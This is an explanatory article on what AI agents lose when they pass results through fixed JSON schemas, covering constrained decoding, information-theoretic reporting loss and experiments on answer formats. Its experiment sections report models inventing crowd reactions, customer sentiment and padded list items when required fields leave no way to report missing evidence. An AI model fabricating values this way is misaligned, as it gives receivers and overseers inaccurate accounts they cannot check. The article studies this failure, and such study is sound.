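# What AI agents lose when they pass work through fixed schemas

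## How agents hand over work and what a schema fixes in advance

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (a system that generates text) chooses its own next step towards a goal. Many systems now split one job among several agents, which must then pass on their results. Builders often have agents do this by filling in forms with named fields and fixed lists of permitted answers, because ordinary software can read such forms. But a form has room only for what its designer thought of, so a remark like "this probably works, though nobody has tried it on Windows" may not fit any field. Both theory and experiment are needed to determine whether forms remove such remarks and whether prose would have kept them.

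### Agents, pipelines and handoffs

*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which an agent receives a task as text, generates a plan, acts through tools such as a search engine or a code runner, observes the results and plans again. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the word "agent" in its guide *Building effective agents* for systems in which the model directs this process. It calls a system a "workflow" if ordinary code fixes the path in advance.

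The simplest workflow is a chain. For example, one model call writes an outline, a program checks it against some criteria, and a second call writes the document from it. In another common design, a central model breaks up the task, gives the parts to worker models and combines their results. Both are multi-stage pipelines, in which each stage works on what an earlier stage produced. Handing work from one stage to the next raises the same problem whether a programmer or a model chose the sequence, so "agent" can refer to a stage in either design.

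That boundary is the handoff, the point where one agent's output becomes the material another agent or a human works from. Some vendors use the word more narrowly. In OpenAI's *Handoffs*, part of its agent toolkit documentation, a handoff is a transfer of control, as when a triage agent passes a customer to a refund agent. The refund agent then sees the entire earlier conversation unless the builder adds a filter.

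Anthropic's toolkit does nearly the opposite by default. According to *Subagents in the SDK*, a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts for one subtask) returns only its final message, not its intermediate work. A research subagent can read dozens of files and return a short report, which the main agent may shorten again before a user sees it. Later agents and users don't get anything the final message omits unless someone goes back to the log.

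### Why builders use schemas

Agents write that final message as free text by default. Anthropic's *Get structured output from agents* uses a cookie recipe to show the problem with this. The free-text recipe includes the line "Prep time: 15 minutes". A recipe app has to find that line, convert the time to a number, separate ingredients from instructions, and handle a layout that changes between answers. In the structured version, the field "prep_time_minutes" holds the number 15, which the app can use directly.

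A schema is a fixed description of the fields a message must contain and the type of value each may hold. It lets software parse a message, and reject it if a field is missing, without calling another model. The software can also act on a value, for instance by moving every ticket marked "urgent" to the front of a queue. This matters more as code takes over the coordination of agents. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* describes scripts that start subagents and process their data with standard programming functions, and such scripts cannot choose their next step from free-form prose. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* that a formatting error as small as a missing brace can make the next program fail. These are good reasons to use a schema, and anyone who objects to schemas needs to explain what the software would read instead.

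Most schemas describe messages in JSON, a plain-text format of names paired with values. Here is a small one, made up for an agent that asks suppliers about stock:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "supplier":      {"type": "string"},
    "units":         {"type": "integer"},
    "delivery":      {"type": "string", "enum": ["on_time", "late"]},
    "delivery_date": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
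    "remarks":       {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["supplier", "units", "delivery", "delivery_date"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The "supplier" field takes a string, meaning any run of text. "Units" takes a whole number, so 400 is valid but "about 400" is not. The number type excludes the hedge "about", a hedge being a word or phrase that weakens a claim. "Delivery" is a closed-list field, which programmers call an enum. Its value must come from a fixed set of options, and a supplier who will send half the order on time and half late fits neither option. "Delivery_date" is a required field, so a message without it is invalid, but its value may be null. Null is an escape value here, a permitted entry that lets the sender decline to answer.

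The "remarks" field accepts free text and is optional, because the "required" line does not list it. The last line of the schema forbids any field that the schema does not name, so an agent that learns of a coming strike cannot add a "strike_warning" field.

Vendors handle optional fields differently. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* requires builders to mark every field as required and suggests allowing null where a field would be optional. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* permits optional fields but places them after all the required ones in the output. Both companies require the schema to include a line that forbids extra fields.

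### Asking for a format and enforcing it

A builder can ask for the format in the prompt. The model will mostly comply, but Anthropic warns that even careful prompting can produce broken syntax, missing fields and values of the wrong type. Cohere's *How do Structured Outputs Work?* documents a stricter schema mode and a "JSON mode", which guarantees valid JSON but does not guarantee any particular fields. Docker's *Structured Output* describes, among other modes, one in which the software checks the finished message against the schema, returns a detailed error if it does not fit, and lets the model try again.

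Constrained decoding enforces the schema as the model writes. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The decoding software tracks the message so far and works out which tokens could legally come next. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. In the simple JSON grammar that *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) uses as an illustration, only two tokens may follow an opening brace: a quotation mark, which starts a field name, or a closing brace.

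Write p(v) for the model's own probability for token v, and A for the set of tokens allowed at that step. The rule is then:

q(v) = p(v) / Z if v is in A, and q(v) = 0 otherwise,

where Z is the sum of p over all the tokens in A. Suppose the stock agent has reached the value of "delivery", and suppose for simplicity that each candidate answer is a single token. Left alone, the model would write "unclear" with probability 0.45, "on_time" with 0.30, "late" with 0.10 and something else with 0.15. The schema allows only "on_time" and "late", so Z is 0.40. After rescaling, "on_time" has probability 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 and "late" has 0.25. The message will most likely read "on_time", and nothing in it will show that the model's likeliest answer was a different one.

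Masking can help as well as harm, and *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition under which it does no harm. If the schema permits the correct answer, and the prompt, expected format and model's prior reasoning are held fixed, masking divides the probability of that answer by the product of the Z values along the way. No Z exceeds one, so the probability cannot fall. If the delivery will be on time, masking raises the chance of a correct message from 0.30 to 0.75, but if the correct answer is "unclear", masking cuts the chance from 0.45 to zero. Nguyen and colleagues expect the condition to hold in practice when the constraint fixes only the format and leaves the answer field open. A closed list also restricts the answer, so its author has to make sure it includes the correct one.

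Requiring even an opening brace can distort a model's output when the model has not reasoned first. A model about to begin with "Ok" gives little probability to a brace, so forcing one sends it down a path it would seldom have taken. Reddy and colleagues measure this distortion at each step as the logarithm of 1/Z, where Z is the total probability the model gives to legal tokens. The measure is zero when the model would have chosen a legal token anyway and grows as Z shrinks. In their example, a model asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and constrained to fill in an answer field straight away wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it wrote an unconstrained draft before filling in the same field, it correctly answered x = 14. This is only one example, but it shows why the order of reasoning and form-filling matters.

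The guarantee covers only the output's form, not whether its content is correct. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that masking governs "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers". The schema's wording also affects the content. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) notes that the model writes each field's name before its value, so the wording of the name influences what follows. Even the form can fail, because a model may refuse a request on safety grounds or hit its length limit before it finishes the output.

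### Docker's ticket classifier

Docker, a company that makes software for packaging and running programs, recommends schemas for agents whose output goes to other automated systems. The examples in its documentation include an agent that sorts customer support tickets.

| Field | Permitted values | Required? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| category | billing, technical, account, feature_request, other | yes |
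| priority | low, medium, high, urgent | yes |
| confidence | a number from 0 to 1 | yes |
| reasoning | free text, a brief explanation | no |

The check requires a message to include its number but not its reasons. The value "other" covers tickets that fit none of the named categories, but not a ticket that could be about either billing or a technical fault. Priority has no such fallback, so even a ticket too vague to rank gets a rank. Required fields like this can lead agents to invent answers. The schema also has only one confidence value for two judgements. An agent that is sure a ticket concerns billing but unsure whether it is urgent has to combine the two into one figure, and the receiver cannot separate them.

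The order of the fields also matters here. The sample specifies a Claude model, and when Anthropic's structured outputs enforce the schema, required fields come first. Any reasoning the agent writes in the form therefore comes after the verdict, too late to improve it.

This sample comes from a manual, so it isn't evidence of what most deployed classifiers look like. Docker also documents a code analyser whose schema requires a written summary, plus a free-text message for each issue the agent finds.

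### Uncertainty, caveats and dissent

People who say that a form "loses nuance" may mean any of several losses, and fixing one can leave the others in place. Uncertainty is doubt about the value itself, as in "the supplier has 400 units, give or take 50." A caveat is a stated limit or condition on a result. "400 units, from the Rotterdam warehouse only" expresses no doubt about the number, but a buyer who needs the goods in Lisbon has to know it. A blocker is an unmet condition that forbids an action until somebody resolves it, such as "do not order before the supplier confirms the price." Dissent is a conclusion, held by one or more agents, that differs from the one the system reports. For example, a second agent may have looked at the same stock list and think it is a year old.

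A confidence field can record only uncertainty, and it can make dissent look like uncertainty. A value of 0.8 might come from one agent that is 80 per cent sure, or from five agents, four of them certain of the answer and the fifth certain that it is wrong. In the second case the sensible next step is to ask the fifth agent why, but the number doesn't show that any agent disagreed.

Even as a measure of uncertainty, a confidence value can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right, and discrimination is how well the value separates right answers from wrong ones. If an agent answers ten questions, gets seven right, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, its values are perfectly calibrated but don't discriminate at all, because the wrong answers get the same value as the right ones.

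Now suppose the agent attaches 0.9 to each of the seven right answers and 0.6 to each of the three wrong ones. Discrimination is perfect, so a receiver that rechecks everything below 0.8 will catch every error without rechecking any right answers. Calibration is poor, because answers marked 0.6 should be right about 60% of the time, and here all of them are wrong. Together, the ten values imply about two errors, but there were three. Discrimination matters more when the receiver is choosing which answers to recheck, and calibration matters more when it is estimating the overall risk.

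### A reviewer's paragraph becomes a form

The following example is invented. An agent reviews a change to a computer program and writes:

> Three of the four tests pass. The fourth, which restores a backup, fails, and I have not found out why. On balance I would accept the change. The second reviewer wants nothing merged until someone explains the failure.

The next stage expects a schema with two fields, so the agent sends this:

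```json
{"status": "pass", "confidence": 0.8}
```

The form is valid, and "pass" is a fair rendering of "on balance I would accept the change". Suppose the receiving program merges any change with the status "pass" and a confidence of at least 0.75. It merges this one. Compared with the paragraph, the form has lost:

- the count of three tests out of four
- which test failed, and therefore that restoring backups may be broken
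- the fact that the cause of the failure is unknown
- the second reviewer's objection, and any sign that there was a second reviewer
- the condition that reviewer set for merging, which was a blocker
- what the 0.8 refers to, which could be the test results, the first reviewer's own judgement or some allowance for the objection

Only uncertainty got through, as a number whose meaning was unclear. The loss comes from the choice of these two fields. A better form could have kept most of the list, and every agent-to-agent protocol that Sander and colleagues sampled allows prose alongside structured data.

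The reviewer had the error message, the code and presumably the second reviewer's reasons, but left all of them out of the paragraph. So a claim that a schema loses information needs one of two comparisons. The first compares the schema with the prose the same agent would have sent. The second compares either the schema or the prose with everything the sender read, tried and concluded.

Comparing a form with the full record can give a very different figure from comparing it with a prose paragraph. If a record contains ten qualifications, and the paragraph keeps six of them while the form keeps one, the form has lost nine. Prose would have lost four of those anyway, so only the other five are due to choosing a form. A test that compared only the form with the paragraph would detect those five but miss the four that both lost.

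Some current systems let an agent hand over the full record. OpenAI's transfers of control do this by default, and Anthropic offers a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation. The drawback is that the record can be long, and the receiver has to search it for the one unexplained test failure. Anthropic lists keeping the contents of dozens of files out of the main conversation as one benefit of ordinary subagents.

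## Theory: when a fixed message format must lose information

Better fields would have preserved most of the reviewer's paragraph. But some formats lose information however carefully the sender fills them in, and we can work out in advance which ones will.

### Two tickets, one label

Docker's ticket classifier would lose information if it had no confidence field. The agent might give "billing" a probability of 0.99 for a customer who plainly has a billing problem. For another customer, whose complaint could almost as easily come from a technical fault, it might give "billing" 0.51 and "technical" 0.49. It would send "billing" both times, so the next program could not tell the near-tie from the clear case.

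*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generalizes from cases like this. An agent may divide its belief among several actions, search queries or readings of the evidence before picking one, but the interface passes on only its pick. The interface is therefore a many-to-one projection, meaning that many different internal states lead to the same output, so the state can't be recovered from the output. The argument also applies beyond forms, since a search query can hide doubt about what the user wanted, and a tool call can hide doubt about whether the tool suits the job.

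They call the result "confidence laundering", meaning that a shaky decision turns into a well-formed object, which the receiver trusts more than the decision deserved. A filled-in JSON field, for instance, looks as if somebody had validated it. The loss of information follows from logic, because when two different states share an output, the output alone cannot show which state produced it. Whether receivers then become overconfident depends on how models behave and can only be settled by experiments, since a cautious receiver could treat every bare "billing" as a guess.

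The receiver can also form its own estimate. Shi and colleagues agree that this is useful but argue that it cannot fully recover the sender's uncertainty. That is right when the sender had evidence that the receiver lacks. Their argument is less convincing for the two tickets, because a second model can detect the ambiguity if the customer's original message is sent with the label.

People in organisations also draw conclusions from a body of evidence and pass on the conclusions without the evidence, which organisation theorists call "uncertainty absorption". March and Simon's *Organizations*, first published in 1958, discusses the idea, and Luhmann's *Organization and Decision* (2018) devotes a chapter to it. A loan officer who reads three years of bank statements and reports "good risk" has absorbed the uncertainty in them, whether the words go into a box on a form or into a memo.

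The loan officer's manager usually wants just a score, since nobody can reread every bank statement at every level. Agents face the same trade-off between a long record and a bare score. *LProp* (2026), a paper on carrying uncertainty through an agent's successive steps, points out that the score omits the alternatives a later step would need to revise the decision.

### Measuring what a message leaves out

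A confidence field would separate the two tickets. To find out when such a number is enough, one needs a measure of what is missing, and Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, provide one. In their setting several agents hold different pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question. Each sends a message, and a final decision-maker has to state the probability that the answer is yes. The notation is as follows:

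- Y is the answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no.
- S is the information that all the agents share.
- U is all the private evidence put together, and U_i is the part that agent i holds.
- P_i* is the exact probability of yes that follows from S and U_i. P* is the list of these probabilities, one for each agent.

P_i* is the number a perfect reasoner would report from agent i's evidence, so any information lost by sending it is due to the format rather than a careless sender.

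Forecasts get a score called log loss. If the decision-maker gave probability p to the answer that turns out to be correct, the loss is −log p. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a forecast of 0.9 for the correct answer costs 0.105 nats, 0.5 costs 0.693 and 0.1 costs 2.303. Suppose the true chance of yes, on the information available, is q. A forecaster who states p can expect a loss of

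−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = q. The best policy is therefore to state the true chance. Some loss remains even then, because the answer is still uncertain. Its average is the conditional entropy H(Y | S, Z), where Z stands for whatever the decision-maker has besides S. Chu and Shen write this minimum as R*(Z).

Reporting loss is the best achievable log loss from the agents' exact probabilities minus the best achievable from all their evidence:

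Δ = R*(P*) − R*(U) = H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U) = I(Y; U | S, P*)

S and U determine P*, so H(Y | S, U) equals H(Y | S, U, P*). The remaining difference is therefore H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U, P*), which is the definition of the conditional mutual information I(Y; U | S, P*). It measures how much the underlying evidence would still improve the forecast after the probabilities have arrived. It can be zero but never negative.

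The same subtraction works for any message M that the agents write from their evidence, because the derivation is unchanged when M replaces P*.

In the example of the two tickets, let Y be whether a ticket really concerns billing, and suppose that easy tickets (0.99) and near-ties (0.51) are equally common. A receiver that sees only "billing" does best by forecasting 0.75 every time, for an expected loss of 0.562 nats. A receiver with the agent's evidence would have an expected loss of 0.056 on the easy tickets and 0.693 on the near-ties, or 0.374 on average. Sending only the label therefore adds 0.188 nats to the expected loss per ticket.

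Adding the agent's exact probability to the form eliminates that loss. When one agent holds all the evidence, its probability is the best forecast the evidence allows, so sending anything else would not improve the forecast for this question. An accurate confidence field is therefore a complete answer to the many-to-one argument in this simplest case, but it may not be enough when the evidence is split among several agents.

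### Three sensors that agree

Sometimes probabilities are enough there too. Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of being faulty, and three agents each read one sensor on it. Each sensor is right 70% of the time, and the sensors err independently given the machine's actual condition. All three indicate a fault, so each agent correctly reports a 0.70 probability of a fault.

A receiver that averages the three reports gets 0.70, the same as from one sensor alone. A probability of 0.70 corresponds to odds of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, each independent reading multiplies the odds by that factor, so three readings turn even odds into 2.33 × 2.33 × 2.33 = 12.7 to 1, a probability of 12.7 / 13.7, or about 0.93. Someone with all three readings would reach exactly the same answer. This method is called summed log-odds because adding the logarithms of the odds is equivalent to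 multiplying the odds.

The sum needs a correction when the agents also share informative evidence. Suppose all three have seen an inspection report that is right 75% of the time and also indicates a fault. The inspection alone gives odds of 3 to 1. Each agent combines it with a private reading and gets odds of 7 to 1, or a probability of 0.875. Multiplying the three odds gives 343 to 1, but that counts the inspection three times. The receiver has to divide out the two extra copies:

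joint odds = (O_1 × O_2 × … × O_n) / O_S^(n − 1)

Here O_i is the odds that agent i reports, O_S is the odds from the shared evidence alone, and n is the number of agents. The result is 343 / 9, or about 38 to 1, which is a probability of 0.974. The uncorrected sum would have given 0.997.

Chu and Shen ran this task with two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. They covered all 32 patterns of readings, half with an inspection that was no better than a coin toss and half with the 75% one. The corrected rule recovered the exact joint probability every time, giving an expected log loss of 0.440 nats. Averaging gave 0.514, and the uncorrected sum was worst, at 0.560, because it overcounted the inspection.

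The agents sent the same kind of report under all three rules, and the reporting loss was always zero. The extra loss came from how the receiver used the numbers. So a form containing only a probability can be adequate if the agents' evidence is independent in this sense and the receiver knows what the agents have in common.

### Two agents, one connector each

Now suppose one agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse sent. There are two types, A and B, equally likely on each side and chosen independently. The question is whether the order and the shipment match.

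The first agent sees that the customer ordered A. The delivered part is A with probability one half, so the agent reports a 50% chance of a match. It would also have reported 50% if the customer had ordered B. The second agent is in the same position. The decision-maker therefore always receives 0.5 and 0.5 and can forecast only 0.5, for a loss of log 2 (0.693 nats, or one bit). If the agents had sent the connector types, the loss would have been zero. The reporting loss is therefore the full log 2, the most that a message can lose on a yes-or-no question.

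Both agents' probabilities are correct and perfectly calibrated, and adding decimal places would not help. Each piece of evidence is useless alone, but together they settle the question, and a probability reflects only what each piece shows alone. This situation is common in software. For example, one agent may know which version of a library a program needs, while another knows which version the server has.

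Chu and Shen tested a fuller version of the task. The order and the product each also had one of two capacities and one of two temperature ratings, along with irrelevant details such as the colour of a folder. A delivery was compatible if the connectors matched and the product's ratings met the order's requirements. Of the 64 possible combinations, they used four for development and 60 for the test. Pooling the agents' probabilities with the corrected rule gave the right answer in 44 of the 60. A model that received the specifications themselves, forwarded by a fixed rule, got all 60 right. The scores were the same for both Qwen models and for a small model from Google's Gemma family. The Qwen models had reported their probabilities exactly, so errors in their reports did not cause the gap.

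The pooled probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases (73%), about the same rate as an agent that always answered "incompatible" would achieve. The connectors match half the time, and a product with one of two ratings meets one of two requirements three times in four, so 64 × 1/2 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 18 of the 64 combinations are compatible. Always answering "incompatible" would therefore be right in 46 of 64 (72%). Checking every combination shows that no other rule for combining the two exact probabilities would get more than 46 right. Whenever the ratings are good enough, the answer depends on the connectors, and the probabilities contain no information about those.

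Chu and Shen also built nine versions of a task in which they could set the reporting loss in advance. Each of two agents received a noisy sensor reading and one bit of a two-bit code. Whether the two bits were equal gave a further clue about the answer, but neither bit alone gave any. Chu and Shen varied the reporting loss from zero to log 2 by changing the noise in the clue and in the sensors. They then compared the log loss of the pooled probabilities with that of a model that read all the facts. For the larger Qwen model, the difference stayed within 0.020 nats of the theoretical loss in all nine versions. In one version the theoretical loss was 0.275 and the measured difference was 0.290, and in another both were 0.541.

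The formula is an identity, so this close agreement does not test it. The agreement shows that the larger model reported and read accurately enough that the format was nearly the whole problem. The smaller model was not accurate enough, and could not reliably handle the richer message of complete facts. It gave 19 invalid answers in 288 cases when reading them. When Chu and Shen gave each invalid answer a fixed penalty, pooled probabilities did better than the complete facts in six of the nine versions.

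### When the sender does not know the question

Both agents in the connector case could tell which of their facts mattered, but the sender in Chu and Shen's lookup task cannot. The sender has a maintenance manual that lists K error codes and whether the machine needs service for each one. The receiver knows which code the machine is showing. The correct answer is the manual's entry for that code.

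If the agent with the code speaks first, the two agents need to exchange only seven bits for a manual with 64 entries. Six bits identify the code and one gives the answer. If the agent with the manual has to send a single message without knowing the code, the message must cover every code that might come up, and the number of bits needed for a reliable answer grows in proportion to K, the number of entries.

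The experiment used 100 manuals, half with 16 entries and half with 64, and let the agents deliver at most 64 tokens per case.

| What the agents sent | Correct answers, larger Qwen model |
| --- | --- |
| The code first, then the matching entry | 100 of 100 |
| One message, with as many entries as fit | 74 of 100 |
| One message, with entries that the model chose | 69 of 100 |
| Probabilities only | 52 of 100 |

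The single message had room for seven entries, and the one that mattered was among them in only 29 cases. In the other cases, the reader had to guess. Letting the model choose the entries made the results slightly worse, because it sent about five on average when seven would have fitted. The probabilities were no better than chance, because each agent could only report 50% without the other agent's information.

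When everyone could see the code from the start, a single message also scored 100 out of 100. So scores fell because the sender had to choose the message's contents before knowing the question, not because it could send only one message.

The way the message encoded the entries also mattered. Writing each entry separately, in the style "E017=1", took 460 tokens for a 64-entry manual. Chu and Shen then wrote the table in hexadecimal, a notation in which one digit stands for four yes-or-no entries, with the order of the rows agreed beforehand. The complete manual and the code now took at most 33 tokens. On a sample of 50 manuals, the single message and asking first both got every case right, so asking no longer had an advantage.

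Compression can make a message too hard to read with the reasoning the system allows. A manual with 1,024 entries also fitted within a limit of 256 tokens, but the larger Qwen model read the complete table correctly in only 22 of 25 cases. With eight times the reasoning allowance, it got all 25 right. The message's reporting loss was zero in both runs because the measure assumes a perfect reader, so it leaves out the effort a real reader needs to extract the fact.

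On the smaller manuals, asking first took three model calls and about 12,200 tokens of processing, compared with one call and 4,700 tokens for the single message. It also depends on the agents asking. The Gemma model left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges and got 35 answers correct, against 37 for the single message.

Like the agent with the manual, a schema's designer must choose which facts to pass on without knowing the receiver's question, but the designer chooses earlier, before anyone has seen the evidence. This is not very difficult when sorting tickets into queues, since everybody knows the question will be "which queue?" It is much harder for a research finding that a later agent may use in ways nobody planned. An agent that writes a one-page summary for an unknown reader doesn't know the question either, but it has at least seen the evidence.

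### How far the argument reaches

The derivation also applies to messages written in prose. An agent that writes "I would put the chances of a match at about even" loses log 2, just as it would by entering 0.5 in a field. A field can also keep everything the question depends on, as when an agent enters "A" under "connector_type". Chu and Shen's successful messages were structured. The sender picked identifiers from a list and a program copied the matching values, so the sender could not alter the facts. Their result of 44 against 60 compares two fixed formats, neither of them prose. It is good evidence for sending facts rather than verdicts, but it gives no reason to prefer paragraphs to fields.

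A length limit can cause the same loss as a missing field. When Chu and Shen had agents take turns on the compatibility task, still within 64 tokens, the first speaker was allowed 21 tokens and advised to send at most two facts. It had three relevant facts, which would have fit in 19 tokens. The order's temperature requirement was missing from 40 of the larger Qwen model's 60 exchanges, and its score fell to 53 out of 60. All seven errors came in exchanges that lacked a needed fact, and the model answered those cases correctly when it had all the facts.

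A message loses nothing relevant if, with the shared information held fixed, any two bodies of evidence that would lead to the same message always call for the same probability of yes. If they ever call for different probabilities, the reporting loss is above zero. The message can therefore omit details that don't affect the probability, such as the colour of the folder. Docker's form has five categories and four priorities, so its labels can distinguish only 20 kinds of ticket. That is enough if all tickets with the same pair of labels should get the same treatment, but relevant information is lost if only some of them need a phone call first.

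Log loss is also a stricter standard than many receivers need. The program that merges any change with a confidence of at least 0.75 will merge at both 0.80 and 0.95. A format that doesn't distinguish those two values would increase log loss, but it wouldn't affect what the program does unless somebody raised the threshold to 0.90.

Whether a message meets the condition also depends on the question the receiver needs to answer. A connector type shows whether two parts match, but not whether the parcel will arrive by Friday. One agent's exact probability is all a receiver needs for "is this right?" but may be useless for "what should I do about it?" The stronger part of Shi and colleagues' case against single scores is that the same low score can come from an ambiguous request, a thin search or an unsuitable tool. These call for asking the user, searching again and switching tools, respectively,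 but the score does not show which response is needed. They propose attaching a signal taken from the model's hidden internal state, though they grant that scores and written explanations work well enough when the risk is simple.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* distinguishes direct uncertainty, which concerns the fact itself, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the underlying evidence. An agent that has read fifty evenly divided studies and an agent that has read none may both report 0.5. If the receiver must bet at once, the two reports are equivalent. If it could first spend an hour looking for more evidence, that hour would probably be far more useful when the agent has read nothing, but the receiver can't tell from the number which agent sent it.

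Structured messages can carry the reasons behind a belief if somebody designs them to. Cohen and Grinberg, in *A Framework for Heuristic Reasoning about Uncertainty*, proposed that a reasoning program keep "endorsements", explicit records of the reasons for believing or disbelieving a hypothesis. The program would rank these records and carry them from one inference to the next. They compared it to a bureaucracy, in which work moves to the next stage only after an official endorses it. A modern version would be a schema with a free-text list of reasons for and against a hypothesis, though the sender would still have to recognise a reason as worth writing down.

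## Experiments that change only the answer format

Chu and Shen's calculations show what a format loses when the sender reports exactly what its evidence supports. A real model may do worse by making up an answer when the form requires one and the evidence contains none. Researchers can test for this by giving a model the same input and question several times and changing only the answer format.

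### A post with no visible replies

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, ran such a test on thirteen models. The input was a social media post with its engagement counts, for instance 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The model had to describe how people were reacting. With no replies to read, any concrete account of what people were saying or feeling counted as an invention. Usman used forty posts, on subjects from health claims to personal finance, and three formats:

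- prose of two to four sentences, in which the model could simply write that it had no replies to go on
- a schema with escape values, in which every field accepted either "insufficient_evidence" or null
- a schema with required fields only, including a sentiment from a closed list and a list of themes with a minimum length

A program scored the forms by checking whether the fields held concrete values. A language model judged the prose, which needs interpretation. A second judge from another model family agreed with it in 93% of cases. The table shows the share of trials in which each model invented something.

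| Model | Prose | Schema with escape values | Schema with required fields only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect most clearly. It invented a reaction in one of forty trials when answering in prose, but in every trial when the JSON form had required fields. In one example, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. It invented none when the JSON form included escape values, so the cause was the lack of a permitted way to report missing evidence rather than JSON itself.

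Explicit permission to abstain can affect a model's answers even when the format stays the same. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports a test in which models were asked to rate a patient's pain from a speech transcript that held no information about it. When the prompt no longer explicitly allowed them to abstain, the smallest model invented ratings about six times as often.

Escape values helped the nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, much less. Eight of them still invented a reaction in at least 92% of trials, and the ninth, Gemma 4 26B, did so in 60%. But most of these models also invented reactions in prose, so switching to a form could not raise their rates much. Sonnet 4.6 also invented a reaction in 98% of prose trials. Haiku 4.5 invented one in just over half of its prose answers, but it refused to fill in the form with required fields in all forty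 trials.

The evidence that requiring a form makes an otherwise honest model fabricate answers comes mainly from GPT-5.5. The smaller Gemma model also fabricated much more often with the form, rising from 65% to 100%. Most of the other models would have made up an answer even if they had been asked for a paragraph instead.

### Closed lists and free text

Usman repeated the test with twenty customer support tickets. Each listed details such as its priority, the length of the call and the number of earlier contacts, but in place of the customer's words it had only a note that nobody had transcribed the audio. GPT-5.5 invented something in every trial with required fields, but never when it answered in prose or had escape values.

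This time Usman also counted the made-up values in each field. GPT-5.5 made up the customer's sentiment in all 20 trials, choosing from a closed list that had no value for missing information. For example, it inferred from a high priority and three earlier contacts that the customer was "frustrated". It made up the representative quote in none of the trials, because that field took free text and it could write "no quote available".

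That explanation is plausible, but the two fields differ in more than their type. A high priority and repeated calls are some evidence of frustration, but nothing in the ticket could indicate the customer's exact words. A cleaner test would be to request the sentiment twice, once from a closed list and once as free text. The result for the required list of complaints also fits the rule poorly. Usman includes lists with a minimum length among the fields that can't hold a hedge, yet GPT-5.5 invented complaints in only 3 of 20 trials.

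The 100% figure counts a whole form as a failure if even one field was invented. The field counts show that most of the failed ticket forms contained a made-up sentiment but correctly noted that there was no quote. That note would have given some warning to a receiver that read both fields, but not to a program that read only the sentiment.

Results for the Claude models changed completely between the two subjects. Sonnet 4.6 invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of its required forms, but neither it nor Haiku 4.5 nor Opus 4.8 invented anything about a customer in any format. All four closed models filled in every required field correctly when they had the transcript, so the models were not simply being cautious about tickets. Usman suggests that safety training may treat making up what one person said as a harm and summing up a crowd as ordinary inference. The ticket form's request for a verbatim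 quote may also have made the missing evidence harder to overlook. Whatever the reason, a builder cannot assume that a model that is honest on one form will be honest on the next.

### Refusals, enforcement and instructions

Haiku and Opus mostly avoided inventing reactions by breaking the format. Haiku answered all forty required forms about posts with a prose explanation of why it could not fill them in honestly, and Opus refused 39 of 53. The receiving software cannot distinguish a prose explanation from a malfunction, a problem Usman calls the "refusal tax". On the tickets, Opus more usefully returned valid JSON in its own layout, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. That still fails a check against the expected schema, but a program can at least extract the reason.

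Constrained decoding prevents both kinds of refusal. Usman tested it on five open-weight models using the posts. The models invented reactions in 98 to 100% of trials without escape values, about as often as before, and in 100% with them, even though the decoder then allowed "insufficient_evidence".

The models were able to use an escape value, since they entered one 12 times for the level of controversy in about 200 trials. They never entered one for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. Usman concludes that they avoid it where using it would mean giving up an answer. A simpler explanation is that a model can easily guess "positive" from 12,400 likes but can infer less about controversy from them. Either way, allowing an escape value did not stop these models from inventing the answers that mattered. Usman did not run the closed models under enforcement, so the experiment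 does not show what Haiku would have written if it could not refuse.

Many builders try to prevent invention with an instruction in the prompt. Usman added one that forbade the model to infer sentiment and told it to say plainly when there was no reaction data. This had cut inventions from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the prose task. With required fields, it made no difference to four of the six models, including GPT-5.5. The invention rate for Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 100% to zero because it filled the form with nulls, and Opus still resisted, as it had before. Ten trials per model are enough to show that the instruction can fail completely, but too few to estimate how often it would fail in general use.

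### Lists with a minimum length

Usman's inputs were synthetic and contained no true answer. Ordinary documents more often contain some of what a form asks for. Barali and Paudel (2026) tested that case in *Padding to k* with 558 real documents, including emails, receipts, job advertisements and medical case reports. They knew how many items each document contained and asked for lists with a minimum length.

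One email contained a single request, for a colleague to estimate what share of working time would go to one set of matters. The schema specified at least three requests, although nothing enforced the minimum. Qwen3.5-9B returned the real request, a sentence of background, and "Thanks, Alan". All three entries appeared in the email, so a program that checked only for that would have passed them.

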